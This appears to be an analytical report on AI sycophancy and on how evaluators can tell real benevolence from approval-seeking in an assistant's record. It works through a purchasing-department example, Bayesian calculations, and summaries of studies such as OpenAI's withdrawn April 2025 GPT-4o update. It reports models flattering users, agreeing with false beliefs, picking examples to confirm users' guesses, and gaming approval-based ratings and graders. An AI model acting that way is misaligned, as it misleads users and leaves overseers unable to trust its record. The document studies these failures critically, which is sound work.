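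What people want from the system probably matters too. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants the correct date, so agreeing with her wrong guess doesn't help her. But a person describing a painful quarrel may want comfort as well as a verdict, so support gives her part of what she wants. No single experiment varied the errors, the praise and the user's purpose separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

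The purchasing department asks the assistant for both kinds of help. Staff can eventually check whether a delivery charge was correct, much as some of Carro's participants could check the date. But a department head who asks whether she was right to be sharp with a supplier may never find out that the answer was only meant to please her.

### Why people overlook one-sided agreement

People can recognize extravagant praise, but they often mistake a system that shares their opinions for an impartial one. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 3,285 participants (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with chatbots built on four language models. Some chatbots supported the participant's view and others challenged it.

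*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Talking with sycophantic chatbots also made participants more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them, and raised their opinion of themselves on several desirable traits.

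The third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. Some sycophantic chatbots supplied facts that favored the participant's view, while others only expressed approval. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and the validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

An evaluator who reads a transcript for signs of flattery can easily find compliments and discount them. But a chatbot that leaves out every fact against the user's position may give no compliments, and the user will probably describe it as fair.

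Cheng and colleagues saw the same mistake in participants' comments, some of which praised the sycophantic system as "objective" or "honest" even though it was instructed to take their side. In the preprint, they counted such remarks in 7 percent of the comments about the sycophantic system and 8 percent of those about the critical one, which is not a significant difference.

In the source experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. They became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

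Seeing an AI system as impartial is closer to crediting it with integrity than with goodwill, since a judge can be fair to someone she dislikes. But it removes one reason to question the system's goodwill, because people who think they are hearing a neutral opinion won't look for a motive behind it.

### Measuring benevolence by itself

A combined trust score can't show whether a change came from beliefs about the assistant's benevolence, integrity or ability. Mao and colleagues, whose assistant appeared beside a Reddit post, asked about each separately. The benevolence questions included whether the assistant "has my best interests in mind."

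The 270 participants rated the assistant on a seven-point scale, giving it an average of 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. The midpoint is 4, so on average they rated the assistant as competent but were close to undecided about whether it cared about their interests. They saw only a panel with a summary and sometimes other short outputs. They did not converse with the assistant, and it did not flatter them.

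The table shows how strongly two other impressions of the assistant were associated with each belief. A coefficient of 0.34, for example, means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the impression scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the belief, with the other impression held constant.

| Impression of the assistant | Benevolence | Integrity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
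| Seems intelligent | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Seems like a person | 0.34 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

If people see more benevolence in an assistant that seems like a person, developers might make one seem kinder by giving it a personality, without making it seem more honest or capable. But seeming intelligent was associated with perceived benevolence about as strongly. People who are impressed by a system's work may also assume it means well.

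The experiment also randomly varied whether the assistant explained its outputs. People who saw an explanation rated the assistant as slightly more benevolent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and independently varied its competence in the same way. In this part of the study, 58 participants, mostly of student age, talked to it about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

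Raising a chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth increased it by only 0.6 points. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels. The difference between the two effects depends partly on how badly the minimally competent chatbot performed, since few people would trust a system that talked nonsense.

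The results for human-likeness were nearly the reverse. Maximal warmth made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human than minimal warmth did, while competence had no significant effect. Kadambi and colleagues measured overall trust and did not ask about benevolence separately. If their finding and that of Mao and colleagues both hold, warmth makes a system seem more like a person, which makes it easier for people to believe that it cares about them, but neither study tested both steps.

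### Users and evaluators

The participants in these studies were users, or people imagining themselves as users, who wanted advice on a quarrel, help with an email, a conversation about politics or the answer to a trivia question. None of the experiments asked them to decide whether a system should act without supervision. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13 percent more likely to say they would consult a system again after it had been sycophantic, but a person can return to an adviser without being willing to give it control of a budget.

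Carro's experiment comes closest to testing whether people would rely on a sycophantic system, because her participants could choose whether to keep using it. Sycophancy reduced their reliance, but very little depended on the answer and the task took less than half an hour. The other experiments were similarly brief, so none of these studies can show whether six months of agreeable replies would make people more attached to an assistant or more aware of its habit of agreeing.

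The purchasing manager can also read many conversations together, so she might notice that the assistant praises everyone's plans in the same words. She has more to lose than a participant in an online study.

To test directly whether sycophancy affects people's willingness to let an assistant place orders alone, researchers could show evaluators two assistants' records with the same orders and the same mistakes, but with compliments and easy agreement in only one. They could then ask which assistant the evaluators would allow to order alone, and up to what amount.

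## How much can approval-seeking inflate a judgment drawn from an interaction record?

An experiment with two assistants' records would measure how much compliments sway real evaluators. We can also calculate how much a warm record should sway them, and how wrong they will be if they forget that a system may be warm because warmth earns approval.

### Three explanations for ten warm episodes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the purchasing assistant is one of three kinds of system. A benevolent system serves the department's interests, an approval-seeking system does whatever has earned approval, and an indifferent system does neither but is often polite out of habit. Before reading the record, the manager considers the three equally likely.

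She counts an episode as warm if the assistant is friendly, agrees with the user or praises them. The chance of a warm episode is 0.9 for a benevolent system, 0.9 for an approval-seeking one and 0.6 for an indifferent one. The record contains ten episodes, all of them warm. To find how well each explanation predicts this record, she multiplies the chance by itself ten times:

- Benevolent: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
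- Approval-seeking: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- Indifferent: 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

Since the three started out equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each one its share of the total. An evaluator who never considers approval-seeking compares only benevolence and indifference:

0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.006) ≈ 0.98

An evaluator who considers all three gets a very different answer:

0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.349 + 0.006) ≈ 0.50

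The table shows how sure of benevolence each evaluator would be after different numbers of warm episodes.

| Warm episodes | Never considers approval-seeking | Considers approval-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 5 | 88% | 47% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 50% |

Each warm episode multiplies the odds of benevolence over indifference by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so ten episodes multiply them by about 58. A long warm record can therefore rule out indifference, but it doesn't change the odds of benevolence over approval-seeking, because each episode multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1.

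The careful evaluator's limit of 50 percent comes entirely from her starting odds. If she had started out thinking approval-seeking three times as likely as benevolence, her limit would be 25 percent. The careless evaluator's arithmetic is correct, and she becomes more confident as the record gets longer, which is also when Mayer and colleagues expect perceived benevolence to count for more.

The result depends on both assistants having the same 0.9 chance of being warm in an episode. An approval-seeking assistant might be warm more often, because a benevolent one sometimes has to give people unwelcome news. If the approval-seeking assistant's chance were 0.95, the careful evaluator would be 37 percent sure of benevolence after ten warm episodes and 25 percent sure after twenty. If its chance were 0.85, perhaps because it was less friendly to people who never rated it, she would be 63 percent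 sure after ten.

### Where the starting odds could come from

The example assumes equal odds, but a manager may know something about the model behind her assistant. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the opinion implied in the user's message. It covers 18 models. Among the current flagships, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in ordinary conversation, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored highest, at +28. A manager whose assistant runs on a low-scoring model could reasonably start with lower odds of approval-seeking.

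She shouldn't lower them too far, because every model went along with doubtful claims much more readily when the prompt was an instruction. Purchasing staff probably give their assistant instructions more often than they debate with it.

The vendor might also assure her that it doesn't train its model on users' ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) give a reason to put little weight on this assurance. They measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models, on three tests each. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

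This finding also limits how much of today's sycophancy we can attribute to the reward process that Shapira and colleagues analyzed. However, the models were small, and commercial developers may rely more on preferences. People or other models may also have written the example conversations to please their readers, in which case approval shaped the models indirectly.

### When ten episodes count as fewer

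Multiplying the ten chances together assumes that the episodes are independent, so that once the manager knows what kind of system she has, one warm episode doesn't help her predict whether the next will be warm. Suppose instead that 60 percent of indifferent systems are warm every time, because their developers gave them a cheerful style, and the other 40 percent never are. An indifferent system would then have a 0.6 chance of producing ten warm episodes, compared with 0.006 in the original calculation.

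If 90 percent of each of the other two kinds are also always warm, the ten episodes contain no more information than the first one. The careless evaluator should be only 60 percent sure of benevolence, and the careful one about 38 percent. Real records probably fall between these extremes. The purchasing assistant has the same underlying model and the same instructions in every episode, and many of the episodes involve the same few buyers.

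An assistant's memory is another link between episodes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. The rate of such agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

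A long earlier conversation that revealed something about a person raised the rate by about 2 points, even if that person was not the current user. An equally long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered it slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used synthetic users and describe the test as a stress test, so real increases may be smaller. But if the purchasing assistant keeps notes on a buyer, his later exchanges with it are pleasant partly because of the earlier ones.

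### Ratings from the people who were pleased

In the calculation, the manager decided for herself whether an episode was warm. Many records instead contain ratings from users, who may have enjoyed the behavior that an evaluator should question.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude.ai had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a model to flag conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgments or personal decisions, for example by repeatedly asking for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

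The analysis can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some of the flagged conversations may also have been helpful, since the flag marks a risk, not actual harm.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a more direct comparison by examining pairs of answers to the same message. In each of three collections of human preferences, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

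| Collection | Who judged the answers | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with true factual claims. Human ratings are therefore much less biased toward flattery than critics of AI companies sometimes suggest.

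The exception matters for workplace records because the purchasing staff, like Chatbot Arena's users, judge answers to their own questions. Those users favored agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The last column of the table fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but the overall figures don't, since the crowdworkers preferred agreement slightly more than Chatbot Arena's users did.

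### Satisfied users come back

Even if each rating were fair, the ratings as a whole could still be unrepresentative. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 employees like an assistant and 40 don't. Those who like it have ten conversations with it a month, and the rest have two. If everyone rates one conversation in five, the assistant receives 120 good ratings and 16 bad ones a month, so an evaluator would see 88 percent approval even though only 60 percent of employees like it.

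These numbers are also invented, but the first part of the pattern has some support. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who talked to a sycophantic system were more willing to use it again. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Many objected to losing it, partly because they found its successor cold.

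Companies may take such loyalty as a sign of quality. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." The protests over GPT-4o suggest that people also return to a chatbot because they enjoy its company.

It is only a guess that satisfied users also rate a larger share of their conversations, and annoyed users might be more eager to rate. If the 40 dissatisfied employees rated every conversation they had, they would give 80 bad ratings, and approval in the record would fall to 60 percent, the correct figure.

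### One impression, several high scores

A rating form might have separate items for the assistant's competence, honesty and concern for the department. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement raised scores for competence about as much as it raised scores for moral trust. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) note a similar result from Steve Rathje and colleagues, whose participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality.

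These studies did not test a committee reading such forms, so what follows is an inference. The committee may treat three high scores as three findings that support each other, when all three come from one pleasant conversation. In the invented example, one warm episode should multiply the odds of benevolence over indifference by 1.5. A committee that counted each of the three scores as a separate sign of goodwill would multiply the odds by about 3.4 per episode and be more than 97 percent sure of benevolence after three episodes.

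### Automated graders

A department with thousands of conversations might have a language model grade them instead of its staff. In one comparison, an automated grader was less impartial than human graders, even though it has no feelings for an assistant to flatter.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote an answer to each question so that it agreed excessively with the user, then rewrote that version to remove the flattery, so the two otherwise differed little. Human judges chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three language models acting as graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

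If two assistants did equally good work and only one flattered its users, these graders would have made the flatterer look far better. Newer graders may not have this bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models of the kind developers use in training, and found that the models favored sycophancy about as often as people did.

Grading instructions can also reward approval-seeking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The criteria for supportiveness penalized answers that challenged the user's position. A manager who used a supportiveness score to measure goodwill might instead be measuring how often the answers agreed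 with the user.

To see what such criteria do in training, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under graders that emphasized each of 20 qualities or its opposite. In all 20 cases, emphasizing the quality led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasizing its opposite, with averages of 39.9 percent and 36.9 percent respectively. However, the researchers had picked these qualities because they were likely to have this effect. For 20 qualities picked at random, emphasizing the quality led to more inappropriate agreement in some cases and less in others.

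Sharma and colleagues found a more neutral grader. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt it into taking over a user's judgment, then used an Anthropic preference model to select among them. Picking the answers the preference model scored highest did little to change how often Claude took over the user's judgment, so that grader would neither inflate nor lower an overbearing assistant's record.

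### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company treating approval as evidence that a model was good. OpenAI published two accounts of the update within a week of releasing it.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that each ChatGPT update combines many small changes to training. During reinforcement learning, the reward depends on several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

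Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check." It says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, and that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed.

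Before release, the model went through three relevant kinds of checks:

- Automated evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. These tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product.
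- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good numbers. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call."

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

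OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the failure came from focusing too much on short-term feedback. It describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous," which is close to an admission that the model showed signs of benevolence without being benevolent.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and their account is less flattering. They report that the update, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem.

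The favorable A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and, among other measures, to test it. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on such a test whether or not it served its users. The testers' unease was vaguer, but only they, among these three checks, raised a concern about how the model was treating people.

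After the update reached everyone, many users complained about the behavior that the test group had liked. One possible reason is that people were now seeing the model flatter others. A user may believe ChatGPT when it calls his business idea brilliant, but stop believing it when he reads that it also called another user's plan for a soggy cereal café promising.

### Answers selected to fit what the user believes

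Users may also rate bad advice highly because the assistant gave them good reasons to think it was right. Batista and Griffiths analyze how this could happen even if the user is perfectly rational and every example the assistant gives is realistic.

In the model, a user with some beliefs about how the world works tells a chatbot which hypothesis she favors. An impartial chatbot gives her an example from the real world, while a sycophantic one gives her the kind of example she would expect if her hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this, so she treats the example as independent evidence and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

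In an invented example, a buyer knows that a supplier is either reliable, delivering on time 80 percent of the time, or unreliable, delivering on time 20 percent of the time. She thinks the two are equally likely, and half of buyers in her position would tell the assistant they suspect the supplier is reliable. The assistant describes one delivery. If it was on time, she becomes 80 percent sure the supplier is reliable, and if it was late, 20 percent sure.

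With a sycophantic assistant, a buyer who guessed "reliable" hears about a punctual delivery 80 percent of the time. Her belief that the supplier is reliable then averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. For a buyer who guessed "unreliable", it averages 32 percent. The average over all buyers is still 50 percent, so as a group they have learned nothing, although most of them now feel surer of their guess. If the assistant had picked a real delivery at random and the supplier was in fact reliable, buyers would have averaged 68 percent whatever they guessed.

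Batista and Griffiths prove that, for any number of hypotheses, the average probability of each hypothesis does not change during the conversation, where the average is taken over what users guess and what the chatbot then shows them. But a user who keeps repeating one guess becomes more and more certain of it.

They tested the idea with 557 people who had to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each sequence, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and how sure they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how many found the rule and how participants' confidence changed between the first and third rounds.

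| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Had instructions to praise and validate the participant | 11.8% | Not reported separately |
| Gave sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

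The ordinary chatbot affected people about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Someone who suspected the rule was "even numbers going up by two" might be shown 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the chatbot may have interpreted a stated guess as a request for an example, so its behavior need not come from training on approval. The game was also abstract, with nothing at stake.

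The study gives evaluators reason to doubt some ratings that look well founded. A buyer may give the assistant top marks because it supported its advice with real examples, but if it chose them to suit her opinion, her confidence is not evidence of its goodwill. Similarly, if a manager remarks that the assistant seems to have looked after her department and asks it for examples from the record, she may get a list that is accurate but useless as evidence, because the assistant chose examples that agree with her.

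Knowing that a chatbot may be sycophantic only partly protects users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100-round conversations between rational users and a chatbot, and measured how often a user became at least 99 percent sure of something false. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to estimate how often it was, made this mistake much less often than users who assumed it was impartial.

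The wary simulated users still made this mistake more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of the chatbot's responses were sycophantic. At higher rates, they noticed the sycophancy and stopped believing the chatbot. A chatbot that only selected among true facts misled them more than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Although the simulated users were judging a claim about the world and not the chatbot's goodwill, the manager faces a similar task when she reads a record in which the assistant was helpful on some days and merely agreeable on others.

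### Would outcomes make warmth irrelevant?

A manager might reply that she doesn't use warmth to decide how much authority to give the assistant. She has six months of orders and can count how many were late, overpriced or wrong. If she extends its authority only when an audit finds errors in fewer than one order in a hundred, her decision is the same whether she is 50 or 98 percent sure of its goodwill.

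Some evidence supports this strong objection. In Gordon's meta-analysis, ingratiation affected liking more than performance evaluations, which supervisors can check against an employee's work. Sharma and colleagues found that approval was well below average in conversations where users had acted on the AI system's output, often by sending a message it had drafted, and showed signs of regret. So people do lower their ratings when they can see that advice has hurt them.

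But they have to see it first. In the same data, approval stayed above average in conversations where the assistant had led a user to believe something false and the user showed signs of acting on it. Even when results are available, evaluators may not use them well. The supervisors in Bolino and colleagues' bookkeeping experiment reviewed the work after every round, yet the flatterer's advantage in ratings grew.

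OpenAI also had plenty of objective measures. Its mathematics and coding evaluations were presumably accurate, but they didn't measure how the model treated people, which the company needed to know. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too sycophantic. The company chose it over an even earlier version to keep gains in mathematics, science and coding.

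An error rate also depends on what the department counts as an error. Suppose a buyer overestimates how much toner the office needs and asks for a six-year supply, and the assistant compliments her planning and drafts the order. The toner arrives on time at the agreed price, the buyer gives a five-star rating, and the department records the order as a success.

Warmth can therefore distort the decision more when the audit covers less of the assistant's new authority. If the assistant will only reorder printer paper at a fixed price, the audit may cover nearly everything that could go wrong. If it will also choose suppliers and decide when to question a buyer's request, the manager has to rely on something besides the error rate, and that is likely to be an impression of goodwill.

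## Which parts of a record separate goodwill from approval-seeking?

To tell whether the assistant is benevolent or seeking approval, the purchasing manager needs diagnostic episodes, in which pleasing the evaluator and serving the evaluator's interests call for different behavior. The assistant's pleasant episodes don't help her, because both kinds of system would have been pleasant. A diagnostic episode occurs when a buyer who is proud of a bad plan asks the assistant what it thinks. If the plan were good, the episode wouldn't be diagnostic, because an honest answer would please the buyer too.

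### Three unwelcome answers

In the earlier calculation, a careful evaluator was about 50 percent sure of benevolence after ten warm episodes. Suppose the record also contains three episodes in which the assistant told someone something unwelcome but useful, such as that a favorite supplier had quietly raised its prices. The numbers are again invented. In such a situation, the chance of speaking up is 0.8 for a benevolent system, 0.2 for an approval-seeking one and 0.5 for an indifferent one. The manager multiplies each system's earlier figure by its new chance three times:

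- Benevolent: 0.349 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.179
- Approval-seeking: 0.349 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.003
- Indifferent: 0.006 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.001

The benevolent system's share of the total is now about 98 percent. Each candid answer multiplied the odds of benevolence over approval-seeking by 4.

This result depends on approval-seeking systems usually keeping quiet. A system will speak up more often if it has learned that people reward candor in cases like these.

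| Approval-seeking system's chance of speaking up | Belief in benevolence after three candid answers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 50% |

In the last row, candor is another way to please people, so the manager learns as little from it as from a compliment.

The three answers also need to be fairly independent. If they all came from one conversation about one supplier, they might count for little more than a single answer, which would leave her about 79 percent sure.

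She also has to count the times the assistant should have disagreed but didn't. If she searches the record for disagreements, she may find three candid answers and miss seven occasions when the assistant let a bad plan pass. With the original chances, speaking up three times out of ten would leave her less than 1 percent sure that the assistant is benevolent. It is safer to pick out the mistaken requests before reading the assistant's answers.

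### Unwelcome advice that proves right

The best evidence of goodwill in an ordinary record is probably a warning that annoyed someone and later proved correct. The assistant had useful information and gave it when agreement would have been more welcome.

Some warnings come true by luck. If the assistant objects to every new supplier, it will eventually object to one that goes bankrupt. The manager should therefore check what the assistant knew at the time and how many of its other warnings were groundless.

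How strongly a warning indicates goodwill also depends on its subject. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found that reward models favored the correction on most factual questions, so training may already have taught an approval-seeking assistant to point out missing delivery charges. The chance that it would do so could be nearer 0.7 than 0.2. But Chatbot Arena's users favored agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter, so telling a department head that she was unfair to a supplier is probably better evidence of goodwill than correcting her arithmetic.

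A system that pleases people strategically might give some unwelcome advice to look trustworthy, just as skilled ingratiators disagree about minor matters. Disagreement on a major matter with someone whose approval counts is harder to explain as a strategy, although a patient strategist might still risk it.

### The same question from people who disagree

Suppose two buyers ask the assistant to compare the same pair of bids. One favors Supplier A and the other favors Supplier B. If the assistant tells each of them that her favorite is clearly better, it has misled at least one of them, and the manager can see this without knowing which bid was better.

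Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind into *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for social sycophancy. They started with 1,591 forum posts whose readers had sided with the writer in a quarrel, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. Then they asked 11 models whether the writer of each version was in the wrong.

On average, the models told each party that they weren't in the wrong in 48 percent of the quarrels. The rate was 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Llama-3-8B. The researchers tested these models in 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4o may also have made some wrongdoers look better when it retold their stories, in which case a favorable verdict on both versions could be reasonable.

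An assistant can also move partway toward a user's opinion without changing its verdict. *Pander Score*, by Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, measures these smaller shifts. The researchers used two language models to generate 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, written as if by users who ranged from doubtful to convinced. The same models then rated the confidence of each prompt and answer by estimating what its writer would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim were true.

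For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

log-odds of the answer's confidence = a + b × log-odds of the user's confidence

The constant a allows for some claims being more plausible than others. The slope b is how far the answer moves for each unit of change in the user's apparent belief, and the score is the average slope times 100. A score of 20 means the answers move about a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief does.

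Suppose a model sounds 50 percent sure of a claim when the user seems undecided. The table shows how sure the same model would sound if the user seemed 90 percent sure, given its published scores.

| Model | Score in conversation | Confidence in conversation | Score under instructions | Confidence under instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 65% | 70 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 59% | 65 | 81% |
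| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 58% | 34 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 54% | 18 | 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 53% | 17 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 51% | 19 | 60% |

The scores under instructions cover only requests where the truth clearly matters, such as one from a doctor who has misread a patient's symptoms and wants a report recommending discharge. Giving a debater arguments for school uniforms doesn't count against a model.

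A model can correct a mistake without refusing the task. In one test, a user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected number. The purchasing assistant could draft an order and add a note that the quantity looks too high.

The models' estimates of how confident an answer sounded correlated at .77 with people's, so the scores seem to reflect roughly what readers notice. But the scores cover only single exchanges in English. A low score also doesn't prove goodwill, because an indifferent system that gave everybody the same bad advice would score zero.

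### People with and without power over the system

People recognize a flatterer partly by how he treats his subordinates. The manager can make a similar comparison if some of her staff have more influence over the assistant than others. If it corrects a temporary worker who never rates its answers but lets the same mistake pass when the department head makes it, approval-seeking is a likely explanation.

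Researchers have mostly tested apparent expertise rather than power, and their results conflict. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect opinions regardless of the expertise those users claimed. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that deference rises with authority when the prompt names someone with a recognized position, such as a board-certified physician giving a medical opinion.

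Some deference to a physician is sensible, since she probably knows more medicine than a beginner. A department head may also know more about suppliers than a temporary worker. Comparing the deference each person receives is more informative when both have the same information, such as a spending limit that anyone can look up.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether the effect of a user's wrong belief on a model's answer depends on who will see the answer. They gave models factual questions along with the user's belief. Some prompts said the user would see the answer and might respond, and others said only an independent grader would see it. The user's belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

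This result is evidence against a strategy of pleasing whoever is watching, but not against a trained habit of agreeing, which would appear whether or not anyone was watching. Every prompt also stated that the model's score depended only on correctness, so a strategic system had little reason to please the user in either condition.

A manager can learn more from unequal treatment than from equal treatment. An assistant that defers to powerful people on factual questions is probably responding to something other than the facts. One that treats everybody alike might be benevolent, or might agree with everybody out of habit.

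### Ratings collected after the outcome

People gave most of the ratings in the purchasing record right after reading the answer. *RLHS* (2025) proposes having evaluators judge an AI system in hindsight, after seeing some of the consequences of its behavior.

The paper includes a mathematical argument for waiting before judging. It assumes an evaluator who compares two options and is more likely to choose the better one when the difference in benefit is larger. As she sees more of the consequences, the difference she observes gets exponentially closer to the true difference. If each extra month halved the error, a comparison made after six months would have one sixty-fourth of the original error. An ordinary rating is made before she sees any consequences.

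The buyer who gave five stars for a six-year supply of toner might give two stars when the office replaces its printers. She could still miss other harm, such as the extra money she paid because the assistant didn't mention a cheaper supplier.

A late rating also mixes goodwill with ability, because a well-meaning assistant can misjudge how much toner an office needs. To separate them, the manager should check what information the assistant had. If it had last year's usage figures and left them out, that is more troubling than if it was never given any.

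### Judges whom nobody flattered

The manager can also ask people who didn't receive the assistant's compliments, since onlookers notice flattery more readily than its targets do. ELEPHANT also uses a comparison with outsiders for its other measures. These concern "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Cheng, Yu and colleagues compared AI systems' responses with those of ordinary people to the 3,027 requests for personal advice that also appear in the *Science* study.

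| Behavior | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Gave indirect suggestions instead of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

A language model labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of human annotators at least 83 percent of the time. It is harder to tell whether the human rate is the right one, since being kinder than a stranger on the internet isn't always a fault. The researchers leave open how an ideal system would behave.

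Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found that measures like these can penalize conversational receptiveness, which means showing someone that you have considered their view while remaining willing to disagree. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite comments that told people they were in the wrong, to make the comments more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for social sycophancy on a combination of ELEPHANT's three measures and a measure of positivity.

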